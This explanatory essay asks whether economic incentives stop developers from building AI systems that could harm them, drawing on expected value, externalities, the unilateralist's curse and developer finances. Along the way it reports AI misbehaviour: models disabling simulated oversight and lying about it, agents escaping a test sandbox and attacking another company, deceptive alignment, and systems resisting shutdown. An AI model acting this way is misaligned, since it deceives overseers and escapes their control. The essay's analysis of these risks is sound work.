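# Whether economic incentives discourage building AI systems that harm their creators

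## What does it mean for an AI system to harm its creators?

An economic incentive is an expected gain or loss that gives people a reason to take or avoid an action. Companies build artificial intelligence (AI) systems largely for the gains. Some of the people building them also think these systems could one day kill everyone, including themselves. If they are right, self-interest should discourage the work as well as encourage it. How strongly it discourages the work is a question for economics as much as for AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it.

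A developer is any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI systems, including public bodies as well as firms (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of work, such as writing code and answering expert-level science questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best-known frontier developers. Much of their recent work concerns agents, which are AI systems that use tools and act on a computer or the web with little or no human supervision.

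### How a system could endanger the people who built it

Developers train a frontier system on very large amounts of data and then adjust it to produce more of the outputs that score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviour. Researchers call a system misaligned when it comes out of training with goals that its developers did not intend.

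Bengio and colleagues describe two ways an AI system can learn the wrong goal. First, the developer may reward an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but did not make its answers more accurate. Second, the system may draw the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither mistake hurt anyone, but the same sort of mistake is a worry in a system capable enough to act on it despite opposition.

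A capable misaligned system might hide what it is doing or resist shutdown, because it cannot reach its goal, whatever that is, if someone switches it off. This could bring it into conflict first with its developers, who have the power to switch it off or retrain it. A system could also harm its creators by taking resources they need. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that human bodies consist of useful material and that people need many further resources to live, so a superintelligent system with other uses for them could quickly cause extinction. It also quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, who thought the likelier danger was a machine that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing something else. Neither scenario requires malice, and neither spares the system's builders,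 who depend on the same air and food as everyone else.

There is laboratory evidence for parts of this. Bengio and colleagues report that models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about doing so. Researchers designed those tests to elicit this behaviour, so the results show that it is possible but provide little evidence of how common it is. According to the same assessment, AI systems as of February 2026 could not operate autonomously for long enough to cause a real loss of control, in which systems run outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Experts disagree about whether that will change. Some find even extinction plausible, while others argue that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The assessment also predates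 July 2026, when, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

### Who the creators are

"Creators" can mean an employee, a chief executive, the company, its shareholders, or a state that runs or sponsors the work, and these parties stand to lose different things.

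An AI system can harm some of the people and institutions behind it far more than others. If an AI agent wipes out a company's customer records and the lawsuits bankrupt the company, it closes. Its chief executive loses the job, probably most of a fortune held in company shares, and perhaps the chance to run another firm. An engineer loses a salary but may have a new one within weeks. An investor who had put 2% of her savings into the company loses only that 2%, because creditors cannot normally pursue shareholders for more than they invested. The state loses a taxpayer. If a machine under AI control accidentally kills a technician, the company pays compensation and carries on, and the investor may never hear of it.

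Human extinction would kill all of these people. For the company as a legal entity, though, extinction is no worse than bankruptcy, since either way the company ceases to exist. Extinction can therefore be a stronger deterrent than bankruptcy only through its effect on the individuals who make the company's decisions. A state differs from a company because its own citizens would be among the victims of any disaster at home, so it would bear more of the damage.

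The parties also differ in what they can do about a danger. An employee can leave. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a warning that the two companies were racing to build systems they could not fully control. His resignation ended his own part in the work, but only a chief executive, a board or a government could have ended the work itself.

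### Four kinds of harm

A faulty product is at the mild end. Users get false answers, broken code and sometimes worse. Bengio and colleagues mention an early chatbot that produced a message threatening to blackmail and ruin a user. Existing techniques lower failure rates, but none yet makes systems reliable enough for critical uses. A newer problem is an agent that damages its own company's systems or reputation, as happened in the July attack. When many agents interact, investigators may be unable to tell when and how a failure occurred. For the July attack, however, SMARTmania describes an inquiry in which two outside research organisations, invited by OpenAI, reconstructed how about 700 agents came to join in.

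Some AI disasters would mainly harm people other than the developers. A criminal might use a model to break into a hospital's computers or to help design a disease. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Even a very large disaster of this kind might spare the developer. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article, published by Insider.gr, describes a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and forecasters about an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population. If a disaster killed exactly 10% of people at random, any given developer would have a 90% chance of surviving.

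The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The next round took place in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for that round. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

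Only about a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied, and the sample probably underrepresents the frontier companies, which publish less than they used to. The answers are opinions about something without precedent. The question also asks about death and disempowerment together, and developers might survive disempowerment, so the 10% figure is not researchers' estimate of their own chance of being killed. Researchers can think the probability is sizeable without it being their main worry. Portfolio cites a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3% named existential risk, roughly the risk of extinction or something comparable, as their chief concern.

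Some people inside the companies give figures as high or higher. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, the Los Angeles Times reports. In video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about half. SMARTmania adds that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented among them. These figures show that some builders take the danger to themselves seriously, but not what the typical builder thinks.

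Opinions on timing vary even more. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Respondents to the December 2024 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2098, and the gap remains unexplained.

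| Harm | Who bears it | How soon | How likely | Can anyone trace it to its maker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty product | Users first, then the company through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers | Days or months after release | Routine | Usually; the product carries the maker's name |
| An agent that damages its company's systems or reputation | The company, its chief executive and shareholders; sometimes another firm | At once, in testing or in use | Has already happened | Often, though less easily where many agents interact |
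| A disaster that hits outsiders | Mostly people with no connection to the developer | Small ones now, large ones perhaps within years | AI already assists real cyberattacks; no agreed figure for mass deaths | Uncertain, especially if a criminal used the model |
| Human extinction | Everyone, the developer included | From a few years to many decades | Median of 10% among surveyed researchers, with disempowerment included (Portfolio); some experts find it implausible (Bengio and colleagues) | Perhaps, but no court would remain to hear the case |

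### Counting the cost

Economists compare a likely gain with an unlikely disaster by calculating expected value, which is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose that releasing a system has an 80% chance of bringing in $100 million and a 20% chance of causing $500 million of damage. The expected value is $80 million minus $100 million, or a loss of $20 million. An action is net harmful to a person if its expected harms to them exceed its expected benefits to them. The simplest reason to think that nobody will build a dangerous AI system is that nobody willingly does something net harmful to themselves.

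That calculation assumed that the developer would pay for all the damage. Suppose instead that it pays $50 million of the $500 million, and customers and bystanders bear the rest. The $50 million is the private cost, the part of a harm that falls on whoever makes the decision. The social cost is the whole harm, $500 million, and the externality is the $450 million that falls on other people. For the developer, the expected value of the release is now $80 million minus $10 million, a gain of $70 million, although the release is still an expected loss for everyone taken together (leaving aside the product's benefits to customers). Bengio and colleagues state that AI developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks from general-purpose AI.

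Even extinction, which would kill the developer too, involves an externality, because nearly all of the harm falls on other people. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means an expected loss of a tenth of the developer's own life and some 800 million other lives. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), concludes that a person who can gain privately by putting humanity at risk will take more risk than is best for society.

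Her example is someone who must either deploy the largest model so far or call off the project. This person thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is the dangerous one, and cares a great deal about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as about their career. To them, a 1% chance of losing that future matters less than losing a tenth of their career. They would lose more than that by calling off the project, so they deploy. The result depends heavily on the 1%. At 10%, the figure that recurs in the surveys and interviews, the expected loss from deploying could be as much as a whole career, and the choice would be much closer.

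People and firms give less weight to gains and losses that come later, and the discount rate is the yearly rate at which that weight falls. At 10% a year, a loss of $100 million counts as about $91 million today if it comes in one year, and about $15 million if it comes in twenty. The danger therefore weighs more in a decision now if it comes in Christiano's "very near term" than if it comes in the 2040s, even if its probability is the same.

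The question is then whether the prospect of harm to themselves leads developers to build a dangerous system more safely, build it later, or not build it at all. Harm to the developer includes fines, lost customers, and the developer's own death. Pure concern for strangers does not count, even if it does a lot of good. The answer may vary with the harm and the creator. For example, a company that tests its chatbot carefully because it fears lawsuits might still risk causing human extinction.

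An individual's response can be just as mixed. Nanda, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, told Palisade that he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work there directly lowers the risk. By his account, the danger affects which job he does at a frontier developer but has not so far been a reason to leave. If everyone at such a company reasoned as he does, more of its staff would work on safety, and the company would keep building AI systems.

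## Why might nobody build an AI system they expect to harm them?

Neel Nanda's reasoning makes most sense if frontier systems will arrive whether or not he works on them. Many people who worry about AI assume they will, because the potential profit seems too great for anyone to stop. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that these people overestimate the financial incentive. She was writing for readers who feared extinction from AI but dismissed slowing it down, and she argues, in part, that nobody has an economic reason to build a machine that will ruin them.

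### A machine that nobody wants

Grace starts with machines that are possible but useless. One of her examples is a machine that spreads caviar on roads. Nobody makes one because nobody would want to own it.

She puts some kinds of AI in the same category. Suppose our best understanding is that a kind of AI would impose huge net costs on its creators. It is then at least as useless to them as the caviar machine. Someone might still build it by mistake, but there is "not some deep economic force pulling us to make them". In steps, the argument runs:

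1. People do not knowingly build something that they expect to cost them more than they gain from it.
2. Some kinds of AI system would cost their creators far more than the creators gained.
3. The people who decide whether to build such a system know this.
4. Therefore, nobody will deliberately build such a system.

Grace does not number her premises, and she leaves the third mostly implicit. The argument depends on it, because a danger can't deter builders who don't know about it.

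This argument is about systems whose expected value to their creators is hugely negative even with the earnings counted, so the size of the AI market does not answer it. Suppose a system will earn its owner $10 billion and kill everyone a week later. Doubling the earnings to $20 billion gives her no better reason to build it, because nobody will be alive to spend the money.

Coordination also looks easier if advanced AI is bad for each individual who might build it, because spreading accurate information about the danger could then achieve much of what a treaty would. Grace observes that people around the world eat almost no sand, without any treaty, because almost nobody would benefit from eating it and everybody knows that. Treaties often need inspectors because each country could gain by cheating, an incentive that is missing in the case of sand. Grace adds that the world would still need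 to deal with irrational people and people with unusual values.

Grace suspects that economic forces are weaker than people think, even when a technology is valuable. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She also lists valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons. Penicillin shows that a large benefit does not guarantee fast development, but it is weaker evidence about frontier AI, which several large companies are already competing to develop.

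A forum post, *Incentives and Selection*, makes the related objection that arguments for AI risk tend to show that an AI system could behave dangerously, but not that the behaviour would be profitable, and so establish that a disaster is possible rather than likely. The objection is fair, but a profitable system can also behave in unprofitable ways. For example, OpenAI had a lot to gain from agents skilled enough to attack Hugging Face, even though it had nothing to gain from the attack its agents carried out.

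Premise 2 is harder to satisfy than it looks, because Grace applies it to a system that destroys the world "with high probability" when someone gives it a task, and few prominent people in AI expect anything so certain. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% to 20%, and that Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. It also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. These figures are for AI as a whole, so someone who gives AI a 20% chance of killing everyone may think the next model accounts for very little of that risk.

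In August 2022, four months before the essay, Grace considered much the same argument for AI Impacts and concluded that it fails for systems that merely pose a risk of extinction. The two texts are consistent, because nobody sane would build a machine that was nearly certain to kill them, but many people might build one with a 1% chance of killing them and a good chance of making them rich.

The economist Joshua Gans thinks this roughly describes the current situation. He recounts a conference at which quite a few participants saw a good chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He thinks the only known way to deal with that risk is to slow AI improvement drastically, and that people are not doing so because AI's economic value is too high. If he is right, premise 2 is false of today's AI as its builders see it. But he assumes this explanation without testing it, and people might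 also continue because they doubt the danger or expect someone else to build the system.

### Do markets punish unsafe developers?

Grace's argument depends on people foreseeing the harm, while computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely more on what happens to careless companies afterwards. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that businesses will keep people in control of AI mainly because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". They think market forces will often give companies enough reason to prevent accidents, and that regulation should cover the cases where they don't.

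Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, they write, reportedly has a strong safety culture, puts its cars on the road cautiously, and has the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse results. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and Tesla has often been accused of using its customers as testers. Uber had to sell its unit, and Cruise was due to close in 2025. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was too early to say how much its attitude to safety would hurt it. They believe safety helped cause commercial success in this industry.

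The evidence for this is strongest for Cruise, because the mechanism is clear. Cruise lost its licence, which Narayanan and Kapoor call a big part of the reason it fell behind Waymo. But a regulator, not the market, took the licence away. Narayanan and Kapoor describe regulation's role as "small but helpful", which seems too modest if losing the licence set Cruise back so much. Four companies are also a very small sample, and Waymo may have been both safer and more successful because it had better engineers.

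Narayanan and Kapoor say that markets do not always work this way. They say that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, and cite American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early aviation. Companies in these industries could leave other people to bear the consequences of poor safety, and customers could not easily judge how safe a product was. Their example from AI is social media, where the algorithms that choose what users see may have caused a lot of harm. Tracing a particular harm to a particular product is very difficult, unlike tracing a crash to the company behind a self-driving car, so social media companies suffered less for the harm.

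They also concede that the threat of bankruptcy offers little reassurance if a company is so large that its failure could destroy civilisation. If a robotaxi company has a crash and loses its licence, its competitors can learn from the mistake, but a large enough disaster would leave no competitors to learn from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an organisation would notice dangerous behaviour early, because a system has to behave well in a setting like a shop before anybody lets it run a power grid. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This is a good argument for systems that fail openly, but a capable system might behave well in tests and badly once it has more power, a possibility that researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge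 that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. If detection falls behind, a system's good behaviour in a shop will be little evidence that it would run a power grid safely.

The July attack is evidence for both sides. OpenAI's agents misbehaved during testing, before any customer depended on them, which is when Narayanan and Kapoor would expect problems to appear. But the test harmed another company.

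### Would engineers switch on a dangerous system?

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), imagines a malevolent, all-powerful "Doomsday Computer" that nobody can tamper with, and advises, "Don't build one." He also argues that it is self-refuting to fear that an AI system would wreck the world by pursuing a badly chosen goal too literally. Such scenarios assume that people would be brilliant enough to design an all-knowing machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and that the machine would be clever enough to rewire human brains but too stupid to understand what people had meant. In his view, engineers develop AI bit by bit, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it for safety, as they do with other technologies. He points out that death rates from accidents at work, at home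 and in transport have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the early twentieth century.

Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist. He told reporters in 2023 that people would still be able to switch AI off, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). In a later interview with TIME (*Yann LeCun*), he compared the fear of a superintelligent system escaping as soon as someone switches it on to a plan from 1960 to build the first transatlantic jet, skip the testing and put a thousand people on board. He said nobody would do that, and that airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering. TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error involved had killed thousands of passengers.

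The editors' note points to the main weakness in comparing AI with planes and factories. Engineers made those safe largely by studying accidents, which was possible because each accident left nearly everyone alive. The same method would work for AI if its serious accidents also start small, but not if the first one kills the engineers.

LeCun and Pinker also assume that engineers would recognise the danger. A comment on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes LeCun as saying that, at worst, engineers would fail to find a good way to make such systems safe and "we won't deploy them." Another commenter replies that the real disagreement is about how much warning people would get, and how reliably a company such as Meta would stop if it had found no way to make its AI safe. LeCun's "if you realize" addresses the first point but not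 the second, because an engineer who knows that a system is unsafe may not be the one who decides whether to release it.

Pinker's two premises are also more extreme than the danger requires. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had challenged Pinker to a debate, answers a related point about perfect omniscience in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He says his own argument requires only that successive models keep getting more intelligent and at some point surpass humans. The builders also don't have to be geniuses and idiots at once, because a team can train a very capable system without understanding it well.

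Pinker has since become less confident in AI developers. His September 2026 letter, *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, still rejects predictions of doom. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, he also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had failed to foresee how recklessly AI companies would release products. He now wants independent oversight and accountability as well as careful engineering. This concession is significant because his earlier argument relied on a culture of safety that would keep engineers from releasing untested machines. If companies release products recklessly, that culture is weaker than he thought, at least in this industry.

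### Where the argument can fail

Each of the following would let someone build a harmful system despite Grace's argument. She mentions the first two herself.

- **The builders are mistaken.** They think the system will benefit them when it will actually harm them.
- **The gains come before the harm.** A scientist might care more about a success next year than about a disaster decades away, especially if she discounts distant harm heavily.
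- **Other people bear the harm.** The system is a net cost to the world but not to its developer.
- **A rival would build it anyway.** Refusing would then cost the developer its profits without preventing the disaster. Grace replies that a rival's plans are no reason to race towards near-certain death.
- **The danger accumulates.** Many steps together lead to a disaster, but none of them looks harmful when someone takes it.

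A developer who fully understands the danger can still build the system if the harm is distant, falls on others or seems bound to happen anyway. If the harm comes from a mistake or accumulates gradually, the developer may never face a decision that looks bad, so even someone who cared only about survival could build a system that harms them.

### Builders who are wrong about the danger

LeCun's own account of the recent incidents describes an error. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that he blames rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, which are isolated environments where engineers can test programs safely. If he is right, nobody decided to let an agent loose, and the engineers wrongly thought they had closed the sandbox. Bad engineering of this kind is how people come to build things they would not choose to build, although LeCun meant his explanation as reassurance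 because it makes the problem sound ordinary.

The chance of a mistake increases with the number of developers, even if they are all careful and well-meaning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes the problem. Suppose that several people can each take an action that affects all of them, and each will take it if he thinks it worthwhile. Their judgements will differ, and the most optimistic person is the most likely to act. He may well be optimistic because he has made a mistake. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that one of them will be wrong enough to do so.

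For example, ten teams might be considering the same AI project, which would harm all of them if any one team built it. Its true value to each team is minus 1, but the teams don't know this and have to estimate it. Their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A team builds if its estimate is above zero, so it must overestimate the value by more than one standard deviation. The chance of that is about 15.9%, so each team has an 84.1% chance of correctly deciding not to build. The chance that all ten decide correctly is 0.841 to the tenth power, or about 18%, which leaves about an 82% chance that at least one team builds.

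The calculation gives different results for other projects and other numbers of teams:

| Number of teams | Chance that at least one builds, if the true value is −1 | If it is −2 | If it is −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 2.7% |

Grace's comparison with sand works when the harm is large relative to the errors people make about it, as in the right-hand column. There, almost nobody misjudges the harm, and twenty teams are nearly as safe as one. In the left-hand column, the typical team still judges correctly, but that is not enough to protect anyone. Extinction would be an enormous harm, but opinions about its likelihood also differ enormously. Geoffrey Irving puts the chance at about half, while LeCun told Fortune that he has "zero concerns" about it (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns'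 about human extinction*). LeCun has his own AI company, AMI Labs, and Grace's argument gives him no reason to close it.

The ten teams are a simplification. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier system, so there may be fewer than ten teams. Real developers also read the same research and use similar methods, so their errors are not independent. If half the variance in the errors is common to all ten teams, the chance that at least one builds falls from 82% to about 54%. However, shared errors also make the teams more likely to go wrong together. *Facing AI extinction* (2023) gives an AI researcher's own account of assuming that colleagues must have good reasons for not worrying about extinction, then concluding after ten years in the field that the main reasons were cultural and historical. An outsider would therefore have been wrong to count each colleague's lack of worry as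 an independent judgement.

The teams could protect themselves by pooling their estimates. If all ten averaged their independent estimates and built only if the average was above zero, the chance of building would fall from 82% to less than 0.1%. Bostrom and his co-authors similarly recommend that people who could each act alone discuss the decision or defer to the group first. This supports Grace's hope that good information could do much of what a treaty would do. But the teams would have to share what they know, and companies keep a lot of what they know about their models secret from competitors. A team could also take the others' reluctance as a warning that it had missed something, though in a competitive industry it might see an opportunity instead.

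### Danger that builds up in small steps

Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, gives the example of someone who needs a lawyer. An AI lawyer costs $100 and a human one costs $10,000. The client believes that the AI system has bad motives, and that humanity is gradually losing power as money and resources move to systems like it. She cares about this, but her own choice hardly affects it. She isn't willing to pay $9,900 more to avoid such a small harm, so she hires the AI lawyer.

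Suppose that 100 million people can each save $9,900 by hiring an AI lawyer, and that if they all do, each will eventually suffer a loss equivalent to $50,000. Each ends up $40,100 worse off. But if the harm grows in proportion to the number of clients, each client's decision adds only a twentieth of a cent to her own loss. Nobody here builds or buys a system that she expects to harm her. The company that makes the AI lawyer has a popular product, though its staff may eventually lose as much as everyone else.

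Small risks can also add up for a single developer. In Grace's other example, a person deploys a model at a 1% risk to save their career. If nothing goes wrong, they will face the same choice over a larger model. With a 1% risk each time, the total risk is about 10% after ten models, 50% after 69 and 63% after 100. Another forum post, *How reasonable is taking extinction risk*, compares this to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. With one bullet in six chambers, the player would have about a 1 in 80 million chance of surviving all the rounds.

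The post concludes that a society which accepts extinction risks virtually guarantees its own extinction. This is true only if the risk from each model stays about the same. If developers learned enough from each model to halve the risk of the next, from 1% to 0.5% and then 0.25%, the total would never reach 2% however many models they built. The risk per model could also rise, since each new model is more capable than the last. A run of harmless releases does not show whether the risk is falling, steady or rising, because a developer with a 1% risk each time would still get through ten releases safely about 90% of the time.

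In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun argued that no superhuman system could suddenly appear and rule humanity, because AI develops step by step in many different fields (reported in 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학*). Gradual progress gives people more time to notice a problem, but it also makes any one release less likely to look alarming enough to stop.

Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar temptation in ordinary businesses. Checking an AI system's work takes time, so companies will always want to let it do larger tasks from start to finish, though this makes the system harder to understand and control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the resulting risks to act as a natural check. That seems right if each loss of control soon harms the company. But if the extra autonomy saves money for years before the harm arrives, the company faces no such check when it decides how much autonomy to allow.

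Grace's argument still applies to the whole series of steps. A developer who had to choose today between building a hundred models at a 1% risk each and building none might well choose none. In practice, it decides on one model at a time. It could set a limit in advance, say a total risk of 10%, which would allow ten models. But the eleventh would look no more dangerous than the tenth, and to keep to the limit the developer would have to give up everything it expected to earn from that model.

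## What do developers gain from building high-risk AI systems?

Leading companies could earn a great deal from one more model. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). It was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). Most of this revenue comes from businesses that use Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. In November 2026, the company raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, the largest on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

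Sarah Friar, chief financial officer of OpenAI, which is still private, said in November that the company's annualised revenue had been close to $50 billion at the end of September. Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so it exceeds actual revenue while sales are growing. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people who said the figure had barely moved by the end of November. OpenAI expects actual revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

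Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Anthropic's 2025 revenue comes from the annual accounts in its IPO filing, which US rules require to be independently audited. Its results for July to September 2026 are unaudited, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes. OpenAI has not published its accounts, so outsiders rely on its executives' statements and on leaks. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports a 2025 loss of about $38.5 billion, based on leaked documents that he describes as audited. That loss is larger than the $34 billion OpenAI reportedly spent, so some of it must come from accounting charges.

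| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion; unaudited company filing, via EconoTimes | $10 billion; press report, via Dina |
| Operating loss (running costs minus revenue), same months | $0.6 billion; unaudited company filing, via EconoTimes | About $13.5 billion; press report, via Dina |
| Valuation | About $1.5 trillion at the IPO price, counting shares promised to staff, via The Tech Portal | $1.25 trillion; the price OpenAI was seeking in early December, via Dina |
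| Spending commitments, nearly all for computing | $895 billion; company filing, via EconoTimes | About $750 billion; press report, via Hindustan Times |

### A bet on future models

OpenAI's operating loss for those three months was larger than its revenue, so its investors are paying for profits they hope to see later. According to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026), the company forecast in a presentation seen by the Financial Times that it would spend $278 billion more cash than it brought in between 2026 and 2030, while its yearly revenue rose about tenfold to $350 billion. Dina reports that unnamed people now put the 2026 shortfall at $45 billion, about 80% more than OpenAI had forecast.

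Anthropic is much closer to breaking even, but its valuation also depends mostly on future growth. Suppose its revenue stayed at the July to September pace, about $68 billion a year, and it kept 20% of that as profit forever. At a discount rate of 10%, those profits would be worth about $136 billion today. Anthropic also had roughly $237 billion in cash and short-term investments, including the proceeds from its IPO and a related share sale. The profits and cash together would account for about a quarter of its $1.5 trillion valuation, leaving three-quarters that depends on growth. The 20% profit assumption is generous, since Anthropic made an operating loss in those months.

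Shareholders expecting profits in the 2030s have a reason to be careful, because an earlier catastrophe would wipe those profits out. But they bought their shares expecting growth, and more capable models are one of the main ways to achieve it.

### Who gets the money, and when

Employees can cash in part of their stake in a company building high-risk AI long before anyone knows how the risk will turn out. Anthropic pays its staff partly in stock options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price. At the end of September, holders of these options had paper gains of $119 billion and could already claim about $73 billion of that, according to figures from Anthropic's filing reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Outside firms' estimates of how many employees are now millionaires vary widely.

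Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and can sell up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. An engineer with options on 100,000 shares at the average exercise price of $2.91 would be $8 million ahead at the IPO price of $83. If the price holds, she can take out about $3.6 million before tax, probably within a few months. She would keep that money even if an AI accident bankrupted Anthropic in 2030.

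The seven founders have much more at stake in the company's survival. Each planned to sell about $280 million of shares in the IPO and keep shares worth nearly $20 billion, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic's $1.5tn IPO puts seven co-founders on path to $20bn fortunes each*. They may have to wait up to a year before selling more. If the company went bankrupt, the $280 million would still pay for a very comfortable life. More money would add little to their comfort, so it probably isn't the only reason they carry on.

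Some suppliers also gain as shareholders. Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the IPO price, and Anthropic has committed to spending about $110 billion with Amazon and $121 billion with Google, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

A state can gain from AI systems even if their developers never profit. If OpenAI never earned back its losses, American businesses and armed forces could still have benefited from its models. Moran reports that the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic in 2026 over agreements on military use, which suggests that the Pentagon sees military value in these systems. But a military advantage lasts only while other states are behind, so a government that wants one has a reason to keep paying for newer models.

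### Why stopping gets more expensive

Developers have to arrange chips and data centres long before they know what the resulting models will earn. Goldman Sachs estimates that the industry will spend about $7.6 trillion on computing, data centres and power from 2026 to 2031, according to R&D World. Much of this spending is under long contracts, which change what a developer loses by stopping.

Suppose a new model would bring in $12 billion and need $10 billion of computing. Before the developer signs a contract for the computing, canceling the model means giving up $2 billion in profit. Once the contract is binding, the developer owes the $10 billion either way, so canceling means giving up the full $12 billion in revenue. If the developer puts its own expected loss from a disaster at $5 billion, it should cancel before signing but go ahead after signing, although the danger is the same.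 Stopping after signing really would leave the developer worse off, so going ahead isn't the sunk cost fallacy.

Anthropic has $895 billion in commitments, of which $69.8 billion falls due within a year of the end of September 2026 and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. The first year's bill is slightly more than a year's revenue at the July to September pace. Anthropic's cash would cover that bill, but only about half of what falls due by the end of 2030. The company therefore looks able to afford a pause of a few months, but it could not afford several years without revenue.

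A developer that stopped work on new models could still earn revenue by selling its existing models or renting out its spare computing power. Renting would earn the most if the developer stopped alone. If all the large developers stopped training at once, they would all have computing power to spare and its price would fall.

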